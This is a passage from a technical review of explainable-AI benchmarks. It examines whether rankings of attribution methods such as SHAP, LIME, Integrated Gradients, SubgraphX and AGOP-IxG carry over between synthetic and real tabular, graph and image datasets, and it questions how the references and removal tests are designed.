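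The definition may not explain the whole gap, because LIME may also estimate its slopes less accurately on XAI-Bench's correlated features. Running OpenXAI's PGI on XAI-Bench's networks would show how much of the gap remains when only the score changes.

Toolkits can also use the same name for different calculations. For example, OpenXAI's Integrated Gradients returns average slopes instead of contributions. A researcher who combines rankings from several toolkits may therefore be combining results for different methods.

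### From synthetic tables to simulated wines

The two XAI-Bench experiments with all six methods provide a limited test of whether rankings carry over from one dataset to another. One used fully synthetic data and a neural network, the other simulated wines and a decision tree. Ranking the methods by each score and correlating the two rankings gives these results:

| Score | Rank correlation between the two experiments |
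|---|---|
| Agreement with true Shapley values | 0.94 |
| Faithfulness | 0.89 |
| Infidelity | 0.33 |
| ROAR | 0.03 |
| Monotonicity | −0.26 |

With only six methods, a correlation below about 0.89 could easily be due to chance. The high values are also partly due to L2X and breakDown, which performed close to chance on true Shapley values in both experiments. A ranking is easier to reproduce when two of the six methods fail each time.

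Some scores give much more repeatable rankings than others. On ROAR, for example, SHAPR came first in the synthetic experiment but last of the six methods on the wine data, so an experimenter who used only ROAR would have reached opposite conclusions about it.

Scores can also disagree within one experiment. L2X did no better than chance at matching the true Shapley values of the synthetic data, but it had the second-best infidelity (0.025), ahead of SHAPR (0.036) and SHAP (0.050). Across all six methods, the rankings by these two scores had a correlation of only 0.14.

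Liu and colleagues recommend starting with the synthetic datasets at several levels of correlation, then simulating the dataset of interest, and finally running human trials on real data. Synthetic data can speed up the early stages. However, the wine data is itself a Gaussian simulation, so agreement between these experiments does not show that a ranking will hold for real wines.

### From planted motifs to real molecules

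GraphXAI comes closer to a test on real data because Agarwal and colleagues ran the same eight methods on both synthetic graphs and molecules. They scored the explanations by their overlap with a reference and by unfaithfulness, which measures how much the prediction changes when only the top 25% of nodes remain. The synthetic dataset was SG-Base, the large graph with planted houses. The molecules came from MUTAG, whose labels concern mutations; Benzene, where the task is to detect a benzene ring; and Fluoride-Carbonyl, where the task is to detect molecules with both fluoride and a carbonyl group.

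They also repeated the SG-Base experiment with a second type of graph network. Comparing each set of results with the original ranking on SG-Base gives these rank correlations:

| Results compared with SG-Base | Overlap with reference | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SG-Base with the other network | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| MUTAG | 0.30 | −0.24 |
| Benzene | 0.80 | −0.41 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl | −0.63 | −0.44 |

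Changing only the network mostly preserved the ranking of the methods. Switching from synthetic data to molecules preserved the ranking by overlap on Benzene but not on the other two datasets. The synthetic data also failed to predict the rankings by unfaithfulness, where the correlations were negative on all three datasets. With eight methods, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.74 in magnitude to be unlikely by chance, so the negative values don't show that synthetic data generally predicts the wrong order.

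SubgraphX had the best overlap on SG-Base (0.324) and Benzene (0.371), but on MUTAG it scored 0.039, slightly below the 0.044 for random nodes. On Fluoride-Carbonyl it scored 0.008, less than a tenth of the random score. SubgraphX searches for a connected group of atoms, and the fluoride and the carbonyl group can be in different parts of the molecule. This could lower its score, but it doesn't explain why the method so often missed both the fluoride and the carbonyl group.

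Integrated Gradients showed the opposite pattern, ranking sixth for unfaithfulness on SG-Base but first on all three molecule datasets. Rankings on this score agreed better among the molecule datasets, with rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.88, than between those datasets and SG-Base.

The cause could be the task rather than the synthetic data. On SG-Base, the network labels single nodes in a graph of 13,150 nodes, whereas on the molecules it labels whole graphs averaging 21 to 29 atoms. A synthetic benchmark of small graphs with one label each might have predicted the order on molecules much better.

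The two scores also favour different methods on Benzene. SubgraphX found the ring most often, but its unfaithfulness was 0.513, the same as for random nodes. Integrated Gradients had the lowest unfaithfulness (0.182), but it overlapped with the ring less than random nodes did (0.044 against 0.108).

The networks may have recognised benzene by something other than the complete ring. The 25% limit may also have distorted the result, as it may have with the planted houses. A benzene ring has six carbon atoms, but a quarter of an average molecule in this dataset is only about five atoms, and a network that relies on complete rings might not recognise an incomplete one.

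A method's rank can depend on whether it scores nodes or edges. SubgraphX had the best overlap on SG-Base for both nodes and edges. Its unfaithfulness was the lowest of all the methods for nodes, but for edges it was 0.548, worse than the 0.419 for random edges.

### A reference that matches the method

Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, introduced a new attribution method and tested it on both synthetic and real tables. The method is a variant of gradient times input. It first computes the gradient $g_i$ of the predicted class's score for every training case and combines these gradients into a matrix, the average gradient outer product (AGOP):

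$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i g_i^{\top}$$

The matrix records the directions in which the network's output tends to change across the training data. AGOP-IxG keeps the strongest directions, discards those with less than 1% of the strongest one's weight, and calls the result $M_K$. To explain a new input $x$ with gradient $g$, it computes

$$e_j = (x_j - x'_j)\,(g M_K)_j$$

where the baseline $x'$ is the average of each feature. The final scores are the absolute values of $e_j$, scaled to add up to 1. Without $M_K$, this would be gradient times input measured from the average.

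The synthetic benchmark has three datasets, each with 5,000 cases, 20 features and three classes. The label is the class with the highest score after the generator adds noise. Class scores are weighted sums of features in the linear dataset, include squares and waves in the sparse dataset, and consist mostly of products of features in the interaction dataset. Only five or six features affect the labels in each case. The reference attribution is the slope of the true class score times the feature value, again made absolute and scaled to sum to 1.

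Katakam then ran ROAR on two real datasets, Adult Income and Credit Card Default. The results for the synthetic datasets are rank correlations with the reference, where higher is better. For ROAR they are areas under the accuracy curve, where lower is better:

| Method | Linear | Sparse | Interaction | Adult, ROAR | Credit, ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
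| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |

AGOP-IxG leads on all three synthetic datasets, but it comes last on Adult Income and third on Credit Card Default.

The reference favours methods that multiply slopes by inputs over methods that measure contributions from a baseline. One class score in the sparse dataset is $\sin(x_0) + x_1^2$. At $x_0 = \pi/2$ and $x_1 = 0.1$, the sine is at its peak and supplies 1 of the total 1.01. Its slope there is zero, so the reference assigns all the attribution to $x_1$. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero assigns 1 to $x_0$ and 0.01 to $x_1$. This is a sensible account of the total, but the benchmark counts the order of the two features as wrong.

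That cannot explain why plain gradient times input did so badly, since it has the same form as the reference. It came last on the linear dataset, although it would have done almost perfectly if the network had learned the true class scores. It did badly because it describes the trained network, whereas the reference describes the rule that produced the labels.

The labels do not determine the reference. A case's label depends only on which class has the highest score, so subtracting $2x_1$ from all three scores changes no labels. But if one of the scores was $2x_1 + x_2$, it becomes $x_2$, and the reference for that class no longer attributes anything to $x_1$. A network trained on the labels can learn either set of scores. On the linear dataset, the filter kept only two directions, as one would expect if the network had learned the differences between the three class scores rather than the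 scores themselves.

The networks probably also learned some noise. On the sparse and interaction datasets, they classified every training case correctly but only about 85% of test cases. Katakam attributes the errors to unpredictable noise in the labels. However, a model that had learned only the true rule would make similar errors on the training cases, so perfect training accuracy suggests that the networks memorised noisy labels. They may have used the irrelevant features to do so, in which case a correct attribution would give those features some weight.

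AGOP-IxG put less weight on the irrelevant features than any other method. On the linear dataset, they received 6.6% of its attribution, compared with 29.9% for gradient times input. The filter may have removed noise from the gradient, as intended, or hidden the network's real use of those features. Shuffling them in the test data and recording the change in the network's output would help show which happened. Katakam left misclassified cases out of the scores because the network may have used other features there, but a correct prediction does not prove that it used the right ones.

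### What the ROAR results can say about AGOP-IxG

Katakam explains AGOP-IxG's weaker ROAR results by the difference between local and global importance. The method explains single predictions, while this version of ROAR averages the attributions over the training set and removes the same features from every case. But all five methods went through the same averaging, and AGOP-IxG already uses a matrix computed from the whole training set, which one might expect to help with a global ranking.

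The differences are also small. The curve covers removal of up to half of the features, so dividing the area by 0.5 gives the average accuracy. On Adult Income this is 78.8% for Integrated Gradients and 80.1% for AGOP-IxG. For four methods, removing the 5% to 10% of features ranked most important raised accuracy from 81.5% to about 82%. The experiment has no random ranking for comparison, so it doesn't show whether any method found important features.

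Credit Card Default is an even weaker test. About 78% of the clients in that dataset did not default, so the original model's accuracy of 77.4% is no better than predicting "no default" for everyone. Accuracy can hardly reveal the loss of an important feature if the model gained no accuracy from its features.

The methods' ranking on the linear dataset has a rank correlation of −0.8 with their ranking on Adult Income and 0.7 with their ranking on Credit Card Default. The rankings on the two real datasets conflict, with a correlation of −0.5, so a synthetic benchmark could not have predicted both.

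### Whether image results carry over

Gevaert and colleagues found many such conflicts between their eight image datasets. For example, they compared DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, which takes much more computation. On ImageNet photographs, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of the images by most scores. The difference was much smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every score, so someone who used MNIST to choose a method would have picked the worse one for ImageNet.

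The networks differed too, from a small convolutional network for the digits to an 18-layer ResNet for ImageNet, so the data may not be the only cause. MNIST's digits and Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothing allow a cleaner comparison because the images are the same size and Gevaert and colleagues used the same network design for both. The results still changed with the subject of the images. Most methods clearly beat random scores on the digits, but on the clothing, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, and Grad-CAM and its relatives did much worse than the other methods.

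Even whether a method passes or fails a test can depend on the dataset. In the test that randomises all of a network's weights, Gevaert and colleagues counted a method as failing if its maps from before and after randomisation had a rank correlation above 0.2 in absolute value. XRAI, which scores regions of an image, passed on MNIST, the only dataset on which its inventors had run the test, but failed on other datasets.

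They also compared a planted-signal test with removal tests on the same photographs and networks. The planted signal was an adversarial patch, a small pattern designed to make the network predict the wrong class. Their score, impact coverage, measures how much a method's top-ranked pixels overlap with the patch. Methods that produce coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM, tended to do better on this score, while other methods tended to do better on deletion.

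Neither result is clearly right. The experimenters know that the patch changed the prediction, but a few of its pixels may have been enough to change it. In that case, a coarse map that covers the whole patch would score better than an accurate map of those few pixels. The patch also has strong contrasts, so a method that only detects edges could find it.

The effect of the replacement value is harder to judge from this study. On ImageNet, deletion scores computed with average-coloured and blurred pixels had a correlation of 0.87, much higher than the correlations between most pairs of different scores. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that different versions of the same score are largely redundant. But they computed these correlations across images for each method and averaged them over the methods. A high value means both versions give a method good scores on the same images, which could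 happen because the network is less confident about some images than others. The two versions could still rank the methods differently.

The ranking can also change from one image to the next within a dataset. Gevaert and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings for different images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The result is 1 if every image produces the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Most scores had low values, and no removal test was consistently better than the others across the datasets. A method can therefore have the best average on a dataset and still be a poor choice for many of its images.
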